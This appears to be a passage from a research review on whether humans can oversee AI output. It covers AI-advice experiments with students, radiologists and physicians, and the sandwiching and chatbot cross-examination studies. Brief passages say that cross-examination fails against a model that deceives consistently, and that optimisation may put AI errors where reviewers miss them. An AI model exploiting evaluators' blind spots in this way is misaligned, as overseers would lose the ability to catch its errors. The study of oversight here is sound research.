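Weak users might still learn to judge AI output by working with it. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves about large language models over three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except a language model. In an exam at the end, the ChatGPT group scored 56% and the others 48%. More students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20 versus 9), so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

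Students' "AI interaction competence", which Anand and Idan define as skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying a model's output, predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who knew little about the subject gained most if they had this skill and much less if they lacked it. This would matter a great deal for oversight, because it suggests that a person can be good at checking an AI without being good at the subject.

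Anand and Idan contradict themselves about how they measured the skill. In their methods, they say that students rated it in themselves before the study, but in their results they say that they inferred it from students' behaviour rather than asking for a rating. If students rated themselves, the measure may reflect confidence or familiarity with chatbots as much as the ability to catch errors. The exam also tested what students had learned about language models, not whether they had spotted ChatGPT's mistakes.

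More worryingly, people may learn less when they use AI to do the work they are meant to be learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, and debugging is the part of programming closest to an evaluator's job. Some people who used the assistant to understand the code, for example by asking for explanations, did well, but they had chosen to work that way and may have been better learners to begin with.

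### Does it matter who vouches for the output?

If Dang and Nguyen are right about judgement burden, AI should narrow skill gaps when someone else checks the output or limits the AI to tasks it does well, and widen them when users must judge the output themselves.

| Study | Who made sure the output was good | Gap between weak and strong users |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | The supplier, by training on successful chats | Narrowed |
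| Shoe questions (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | The researchers, by choosing the tasks | Narrowed |
| Kenyan businesses (Otis and colleagues) | Nobody | Widened |
| Business emails in Argentina (Cruces and colleagues) | Nobody | Narrowed |
| Self-study with ChatGPT (Anand and Idan) | Nobody | No clear change by prior knowledge |
| Brand case (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | Nobody | Not reported; accuracy fell overall |
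| Claude Code sessions (Anthropic) | Nobody, though tests caught some errors | Unknown, as there was no group without AI |
| Employee model (Ma and colleagues) | Nobody | Unknown, as there was no group without AI |

The results from the help desk, the shoe questions and the Kenyan businesses fit the explanation that gains depend on judging the output. The brand case shows that people who must judge the output can do worse with AI than they would alone, but it doesn't show that the weaker consultants suffered most. The Claude Code sessions and the employee model are consistent with the explanation but can't test it.

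The Argentine study does not fit the explanation as it stands. Nobody had screened the assistant's answers, yet the gap between more and less educated people narrowed. Anand and Idan's students also had to judge ChatGPT's explanations for themselves, and those who already knew more about the subject did not gain significantly more. It is plausible that GPT-4.1 was good enough at simple business problems, and ChatGPT at introductory machine learning, that there was little to judge. The formula above supports this, since bad judgement does little harm when a is close to 1. But in that case the gains depend on how often the AI is wrong, and vouching is just one way to keep errors from the user. If we infer from the narrower gap that the AI was reliable, no result could count against the explanation.

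It also assumes that strong users judge AI output well, which they often don't. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a study by Choi and Schwarcz in which AI helped the weakest law students a lot on exams but made the best students do worse. At the help desk, the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly. In both cases, the gap between weak and strong performers narrowed partly because the strong ones did worse with AI.

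I think the explanation is roughly right once it includes the AI's error rate. But only the Kenyan experiment shows a gap widening against a proper comparison group, and it can't separate choosing good advice from being able to carry it out. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give weak and strong users the same AI output, with errors known to the researchers, and have an expert screen it for a randomly chosen half of the users.

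## Doctors with AI advice, and what pooled experiments say about decisions

When a decision has a right answer, researchers know which of an AI's suggestions were wrong and can record how people responded to them. Making decisions is also closer to an evaluator's job than writing emails or running a shop, since an evaluator mostly has to accept or reject. Most experiments on AI advice compare people with and without it. Fewer also measure how well the AI does alone, which is needed to tell whether the person improved on the AI's own decisions.

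In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put the results on one scale with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

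On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because gains were larger in the smaller experiments, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The shortfall against the better of the two showed no such pattern.

The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating content, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain rests on only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something has routine parts that an AI can take over while the person supplies the idea. In most of the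 decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers. An evaluator who accepts or rejects an essay with AI advice is also making a decision of this kind, even though writing the essay was a creative task.

### When the person is better than the AI

Of the experimental features examined, the relative skill of people and AI was most strongly associated with the size of the effect. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

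| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems they pooled, the person made the final decision. They hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

The model of advice used above for novices and experts helps to test this. With u and a as the accuracy of the person and the AI alone, and h and f as the rates at which the person accepts right and wrong answers, the person improves on the AI only if

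(1 − f)/(1 − h) > [a/(1 − a)] / [u/(1 − u)]

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to override a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. For the hotel reviews, the right side is 2.2, and people's ratio fell short of it. For the birds, people alone scored higher than the AI, so the condition is instead that they accept right answers at least 1.6 times as often as wrong ones, which they did. The two thresholds are fairly close, so the difference between them doesn't by itself explain why only the bird classifiers met theirs. The bird classifiers may have been better at judging the advice, or people and the AI may have confused different birds but been fooled by the same reviews.

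These experiments mostly used older systems such as classifiers, not generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, using 420 papers that AI agents found, screened and extracted numbers from. People with AI again did better than people alone, with an uplift of 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, with a shortfall of −0.35. The shortfall estimate comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the uplift. An auditing agent built on a different company's model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, but the researchers describe their own checks as small. Uplift was again larger when the AI was better than the person at the task. The paper reports the effect of relative skill only for uplift, so the evidence that people worsen the results of a stronger AI still comes from the older systems.

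### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

An experiment with chest X-rays shows that people can gain nothing from accurate advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of past patients, sometimes with predictions from an AI model called CheXpert. The predictions were probabilities, such as a 30% chance that an area of the lung was clouded. The researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

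On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. Their model is

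log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(own odds)

where "own odds" are the radiologist's odds that the condition is present before seeing the AI's prediction. Someone who combines evidence correctly has b = d = 1. The radiologists' values were about 0.26 and 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading.

The harm came from double counting. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at. Suppose a condition is present in 20% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI says 30%. Because 30% is above the usual rate, a radiologist who treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight would go up to 63%. But the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account, so it is a reason to go below 50%. Giving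 the AI too little weight would only have made the benefit smaller, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up better off.

An evaluator could easily make this mistake if the same fluent argument led both the evaluator and the assistant to accept an answer. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Whether skill and experience helped

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined which radiologists benefited from AI. They used data on 140 radiologists from the same project, so the two papers are not independent evidence. On a 100-point scale, the AI's effect ranged from increasing a radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4, compared with average errors of about 6 to 14 points without AI. Years of experience, specialising in chest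 imaging, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without AI did not predict who benefited. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between readers' skill without AI and their benefit from it when they measured the two on different sets of patients. When they measured both on the same patients, weaker readers seemed to benefit more, by about 0.36 points for each extra point of error without AI. As with the BCG consultants, this was regression to the mean, the tendency of people who do badly by chance to do better next time. The AI also brought no average improvement, so weak readers had little to gain. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of a three-dimensional form of breast imaging, likewise found no significant improvement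 with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

Experience does seem to matter when the advice is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right advice | Correct ratings, wrong advice |
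|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so researchers studying a reliable AI would have concluded that experience hardly matters. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though still less than half the time. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms alone, so we can't tell how much of the error was due to over-reliance.

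### What wrong advice did

Yu and colleagues found that when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the right one, seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points. Such large mistakes were very rare, so they barely affected the average.

In a smaller study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Chen and colleagues had ten people read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On images where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool.

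On healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with the tool than without it (39% versus 21%), so false alarms did not mislead them in the same way. They may have become more reluctant to report any cancer in the second round, which would explain both this change and the missed cancers. Either way, with the tool they missed cancers that they had found alone. An assistant that lists the flaws in an output could likewise lead an evaluator to miss flaws they would have found alone, because an empty list implies that the output is fine.

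Explaining the AI's advice is an obvious remedy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference, whereas their 2026 analysis links them to larger uplift. Larger uplift does not necessarily mean that explanations help people spot bad advice. In an experiment described by the Radiological Society of North America, some physicians got explanations that pointed to the relevant part of the image, and others got more general explanations. When the AI was right, physicians with the specific explanations were more accurate (92.8% versus 85.3%), but when it was wrong, they were slightly less accurate (23.6% versus 26.1%). The specific explanations made physicians more likely to follow the AI, which raises average accuracy when the AI is usually right.

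### Committing to a view first

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that they think about the case themselves and can compare the advice with their own judgment. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found can reduce over-reliance. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on an AI that was getting worse.

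The researchers asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the recommendation first. The others classified each sound alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

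Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people judging alone, whose accuracy did not decline significantly over the experiment. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Since there were only two options, they could have scored perfectly by noticing the pattern and always choosing the opposite of what the AI recommended. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

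Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, people who decided first caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% among those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups' accuracy changed differently across the blocks (p = 0.037), but the gap in the last block has a standard error of about seven points, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. The result is better evidence that people will drop a right answer they have just given. Schlicker and colleagues point out that participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves.

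The study was small, the collapse to 0% is unrealistic, and participants had only a recording and a few details about each patient. Researchers ran it between October 2023 and May 2024 but published it in November 2026. Its age matters less than it would for a test of AI capability, because the recommendations were scripted.

Asking evaluators for a judgement before they see the AI's advice is still useful, because it lets a developer measure unaided accuracy for each evaluator and each case, and count the right answers that people abandoned after seeing the advice.

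### How good an evaluator's judgement would have to be

The relative-skill result is consistent with uplift, because people gained most from AI where it was better than they were. But it counts against expecting an evaluator to improve on the AI's own verdicts. In scalable oversight the AI is by definition the stronger party, and the gap can be large. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system that could ask questions and order tests correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

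The formula above turns these gaps into a demand on the person's judgement.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | How many times likelier the person must be to override a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 2.2 |
| Emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 4.5 |
| Very hard published cases | 36% | 83% | 8.7 |

Microsoft's comparison did not include specialists, who would narrow the gap. But the demand on the person grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection, even if the person gets no worse. The demand is higher still if the person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, because the person then has fewer right answers to offer when the AI is wrong.

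A developer might still want an evaluator who does no better than the AI on average, to catch rare and serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail decisions, where a few errors do far more harm than the rest. This is a good reason not to treat g = −0.54 as settling whether oversight works. But it also makes the results on wrong advice more important, and in the mammogram and heart-sound studies people caught fewer errors with the AI's advice than they would have alone.

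### Tasks that might escape

People can contribute when they have information the AI lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%. Their unaided readings also contained information missing from the AI's predictions. Combining the readings and predictions correctly would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. An evaluator may similarly know what a user wanted or how a company works, but this advantage lasts only until someone gives the AI the same information.

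Dividing the work may also help. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where there was some division of labour (p = 0.031), but it tested many features without correcting for their number. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both radiologist papers, and Eric Topol also called for separate roles in an editorial described by RSNA (2025).

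Sorting whole cases this way suits hospitals better than oversight. The AI's own prediction decides which cases a person sees, so nobody checks its confident mistakes. Splitting each case between the AI and a person is safer if the person's part would reveal the AI's errors.

The most promising exception is work that is easier to check than to do. In nearly all of these experiments, people saw a suggested answer and had little but their own opinion to test it against, so those who were worse at the task were also worse at judging the advice. But a patient who couldn't diagnose an infection can still read a positive lab result. The evaluator's skill at the original task should matter less when an assistant can supply evidence of that kind instead of a verdict, as some aids for fact-checkers are meant to do.

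## Answering hard questions with an unreliable chatbot

The radiologists could not ask the AI why it gave a condition a 30% chance, but people can ask a chatbot for definitions, facts and reasons. They may be able to check some of these even when they can't answer the original question. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested whether this is enough to get right answers from a model that is often wrong, and people working with the model did much better than either did alone. But in a later retest, on questions that people could answer only slightly better than by guessing, participants would have scored higher by accepting every answer the model gave.

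### Sandwiching

The 2022 experiment follows a proposal by Cotra (2021) in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra's example is GPT-3, which had been trained on so much medical text that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate them instead. It was unclear how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, or tell when they had it. Cotra expected the same problem to arise with future models more capable than almost everyone at almost everything, and wanted researchers to practise on a smaller version of it.

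To do this, they would choose a task on which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs. The weaker group then uses the model's help to try to reach the judgements that the stronger group would give. People who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who speak only English might try to supervise a translator into French. The experts can check the result at the end, but Cotra agreed with a commenter that the training should use no data from them, since nobody could supply such data for a model that was better than everyone.

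Another comment on the post was more pessimistic. Business owners who know what they want have worked for centuries with lawyers who know the law, but the commenter would still expect an owner who was also a legal expert to end up with a much better contract. If people have not solved this problem with human experts, they may not solve it quickly with AI.

Sandwiching can only test models that some people still surpass. Cotra expects the results to carry over to stronger models because a method that had worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, would probably not stop working just as the model overtook the best humans. Whether this is right depends on why the method worked.

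### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, in which existing answer keys replaced the experts and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Participants used it to answer two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions.

The questions in MMLU come mostly from practice papers for school, university and professional exams, and many need specialist knowledge. The questions in QuALITY are about short stories of around 5,000 words. Most educated adults could answer them after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes. They could scroll through the story during that time, and the chatbot had the full text.

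Five people hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it, and saw the right answer after each one. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had scored higher alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) than the model did, because such people could not stand in for weak evaluators. The results cover the remaining eight people.

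| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model did best when prompted to reason through each question 20 times, with its answer taken from the attempt that another model rated highest. People using the chatbot still scored about ten points higher on both question sets. They closed 55% of the gap to expert level on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY, while copying these answers from the model would have closed 26% and 41%. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to 78% on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY.

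This is complementarity, but on MMLU it is less surprising than it looks. People alone and the model asked directly got the same score, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people add most to an AI that is no better than they are. The model outscored its evaluators only with the better prompting, and then by eight points.

The chatbot's help also raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined answer to an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted the chatbot's confident false claims about subjects they knew too little about to check.

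### What the participants thought had worked

Bowman and colleagues thought people did well by drawing out what the model knew, testing it for consistency and then using their own judgement. They based this view on the conversations and on several pages of notes each participant wrote. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the chatbot on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and individual facts before asking for an answer, partly so that a wrong answer would not sway them early.

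Participants also cross-examined the chatbot by using a reset button to clear its memory of the conversation. They could then ask about each of the four options separately, as a true-or-false question, and check whether its answers were consistent. An inconsistency suggested that the model was unsure or making things up. This method could help even people who knew nothing about the subject, which is why the finding seemed promising for oversight.

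On QuALITY, people used the chatbot more like a search tool. They asked it for a passage that contained the answer, then looked for that passage in the story. Even when the chatbot only paraphrased, it often mentioned a name or an object that they could search for. They found it much less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message.

The participants' accounts of why they succeeded are useful but can be wrong. Bowman and colleagues did not compare people who cross-examined the chatbot with people who had to accept its first answer.

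### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

A person and a model together can do better than either would alone through a much simpler strategy, in which the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggest in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that this explains part of the gain on MMLU.

A rough calculation shows how far the strategy could go. Let k be the share of questions to which a person knows the answer, and a the model's accuracy. If the model is equally accurate on the questions the person doesn't know, the strategy gives

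accuracy = k + (1 − k)·a

People alone scored 57.2% on MMLU. We would expect this score if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If they instead deferred to the model on the other 57%, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. With the model's help, participants scored 75.4%.

The assumptions are too rough to expect such a close match. Questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, and people can't always tell which questions they can answer. But the calculation shows that people could get a result like the one on MMLU without catching any of the model's errors by questioning it.

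This strategy is poor oversight because its advantage over the model alone is k(1 − a), which shrinks as the model improves. That advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The strategy catches only errors the person could have caught without help.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the strategy in the original conversations and in those from an unpublished repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. On MMLU, people were right most often when they sent the chatbot no messages. They were right less often when they sent more than one message or reset the conversation.

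| Average number of messages sent by the person | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| MMLU, repeat | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| QuALITY, repeat | 4.4 | 4.6 |

This does not show that questioning the chatbot made people less accurate, because they would ask more when a question was hard or the replies were confusing, and they would also get more of those questions wrong. Cross-examination might have helped on hard questions, but not enough to make people as accurate on them as on the rest. The statistical tests also treat about 400 attempts by four people on the same 100 questions as independent, which probably makes the pattern look more certain than it is.

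The averages also count against the simplest version of the explanation. People sent four or five messages on average even for the MMLU questions they got right, so they were not usually answering from memory or asking once and accepting the reply. Some may still have deferred to the chatbot after asking several questions. To find out, researchers would need to know what each person thought before talking to the chatbot, which Bowman and colleagues did not record.

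On QuALITY, the number of messages made no significant difference. Recchia and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, argue that the strategy would not have helped there because nobody had time to read the story. That slightly overstates the case, since people without help scored 49%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But the same calculation predicts only 72% for QuALITY, about five points below what people scored with the chatbot.

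### A retest with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 people in the UK through the research platform Prolific and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One passage of the 2025 version names GPT-4, but its methods section and the 2026 version both give GPT-3.5. The researchers had already asked the model every question directly, and they gave each participant four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly. They told participants that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and taught them the techniques from the 2022 experiment, including resets and true-or-false questions. Participants first gave their own answer, with a probability.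 They then talked to the chatbot, without using the internet, and answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation, barely better than chance, and 71% of the time afterwards. This is a large improvement, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answer every time.

Participants were much less accurate when the model was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, participants must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right.

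| | Accepting every answer | Participants after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 100% | about 82% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 71% |

The accuracy formula gives 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.375, which matches the observed 71%. Participants caught over a third of the errors, but this added only 9 points because only a quarter of the answers were wrong, and they lost about 13 points by rejecting right answers.

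These judgements are still a better training signal than accepting every answer, because people accepted right answers about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Before they talked to the chatbot, the difference was only about 10 points, assuming their first guesses were equally accurate on the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

People probably got worse at catching the model's errors, though. Tossing a coin would have rejected half of the wrong answers. Unless people's first guesses were already much worse on the questions the model got wrong, they started out rejecting more than 37.5% of its errors. On average, they also grew more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. That shift would take someone from 50% confidence to 69%, compared with 82% when the model was right.

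### How people caught the errors

Cross-examination sometimes worked. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40, people got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. In another 20, the chatbot supported the right answer this time, because its replies varied with the wording of the question and with chance. In the remaining 12, some people seemed to have clicked the opposite answer by mistake, and others had learned nothing useful.

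People therefore caught at most 40 of the 192 errors, about one in five, through the kind of questioning that Bowman and colleagues had in mind. They did so with little knowledge of their own, so this is better evidence that cross-examination can work than the participants' notes from 2022 are.

But the technique depends on the model contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would fail if the model were consistently wrong or good at deceiving people. Training could make such errors more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

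The researchers also tested whether good questioning could improve the model directly. For each participant, they showed GPT-3.5 that person's conversation, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. The best result, 84.9%, came from imitating someone who had held unusually long conversations. Recchia and colleagues think this strategy mostly gave the model more room to reconsider its answers, much as asking it to reason step by step would.

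### Seeing an argument for each answer

Half of the participants in this experiment read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before asking questions. Considering the opposite view was meant to stop them from settling on the model's preferred answer too early. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance, but only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model.

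On the questions the model got wrong, the people who had seen both arguments did better (p < 0.001). Those questions made up a quarter of the total, so even a 16-point advantage on them would raise overall accuracy by only four points.

This is the most hopeful finding in the paper, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and each participant contributed only one answer to it. It is also unclear whether the arguments made people better judges or just more sceptical. People who had seen both arguments moved less towards the model's answer overall. Better judgement should have widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, but the arguments did not significantly change that gap. The group that had seen both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because the other group had confidently followed a model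 that was usually right.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Seven minutes with a chatbot and no other source gives an evaluator little chance to catch an error. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK who had done well on a shorter version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks and was paid $17.50 per question. The questions covered the same subjects as before, except that the Lojban questions were now about translation.

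Participants gave a first impression, read an answer with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using any AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. A randomly chosen half of the participants also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the two words that differed between the options, "klaku" and "krixa". Suggestions like this should let a weak evaluator check an answer, since anyone can use a dictionary.

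The suggestions didn't help. People who got them scored 73%, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. The suggestions did make people less confident in GPT-4's right answers, but not in its wrong ones.

Among the first 67 participants, those with the suggestions did significantly worse (72% versus 74%). This difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer and had slightly different instructions.

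Poor suggestions may be part of the reason. Subject experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had got wrong and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every question had at least one good suggestion, but participants had no way of knowing which suggestions were good. GPT-4's priority ratings were little help, since the experts approved of only 55% of the suggestions it had marked as most important.

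More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The published estimates imply that someone who was 50% confident in a wrong answer at first impression would be about 78% confident in it by their final answer. For a right answer, confidence would rise from 50% to 88% without the suggestions and 85% with them. Part of the increase came from just reading GPT-4's answer, but in both groups, confidence in wrong answers rose again during the research that was meant to test them.

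Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The participants' own accounts support this explanation. Several wrote that finding nothing to contradict the AI had made them surer it was right. One had worked through all of GPT-4's suggestions and taken the lack of any contradiction as proof.

Some increase in confidence would still have been reasonable. If a search usually exposes wrong answers, finding nothing is evidence that the answer is right. The participants' mistake was to treat their search as thorough when they weren't equipped to do it well. A wrong legal argument can also cite real rules, so confirming that the rules exist doesn't show that they apply. To separate confirmation bias from the effect of misleading evidence, researchers could compare the participants' change in confidence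 with that of people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

The researchers did recruit ten people who used only web search, but they report just their accuracy.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer and web search | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with suggestions | 73% | 6 points |

People who saw GPT-4's answers scored almost no better than those who searched without AI, though with only ten people in the search-only group, the true effect could be several points either way. Scores varied more without AI. Two of the ten got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others got only 24 and 28. With GPT-4's answers, nearly everyone scored close to 75%, as they would have by accepting every answer. This is skill compression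 again, probably without better judgement. The ten were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others. Still, a developer who had hired the two best searchers would have had good reason not to show them the model's answer first.

### How much the retest counts against the 2022 result

Recchia and colleagues say their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested. The models date from 2023, the questions had only two possible answers, and the participants were not experts. The participants, who were recruited on Prolific, may not have tried as hard as Bowman and colleagues' participants, who answered 100 questions with the chatbot and saw the right answer each time, so they could learn from their mistakes. In the first experiment, the chatbot's replies could also differ from the direct answers the researchers used for comparison. Some people may have lost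 points because the chatbot argued for the wrong answer to a question it had earlier answered correctly.

Better models might not make the task easier, because evaluators who accepted every answer would score higher and the remaining errors would probably be harder to spot.

The 2022 experiment still shows that people can use an unreliable chatbot to reach better answers than the chatbot's own best, and that researchers can study oversight with existing models. Bowman and colleagues claimed little more than this. They called the method a simple baseline and did not think their results showed that it would work for more capable systems. The MMLU result no longer supports the stronger conclusion that questioning a model lets people judge answers in subjects they know little about. People's prior knowledge could explain most of that result, and when Recchia and colleagues removed that advantage,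 people did worse than the model.

This also weakens Cotra's reason for expecting success to carry over to superhuman models. People who answer when they know and otherwise defer to the model could pass a sandwiching test in many fields and at many levels of ability, since each person would add whatever they knew that the model didn't. But the method would fail once the model knew everything they did. An experiment can guard against this by first asking people for their own answers, as Recchia and colleagues did, and then measuring how many of the model's errors they catch on questions they couldn't answer alone.

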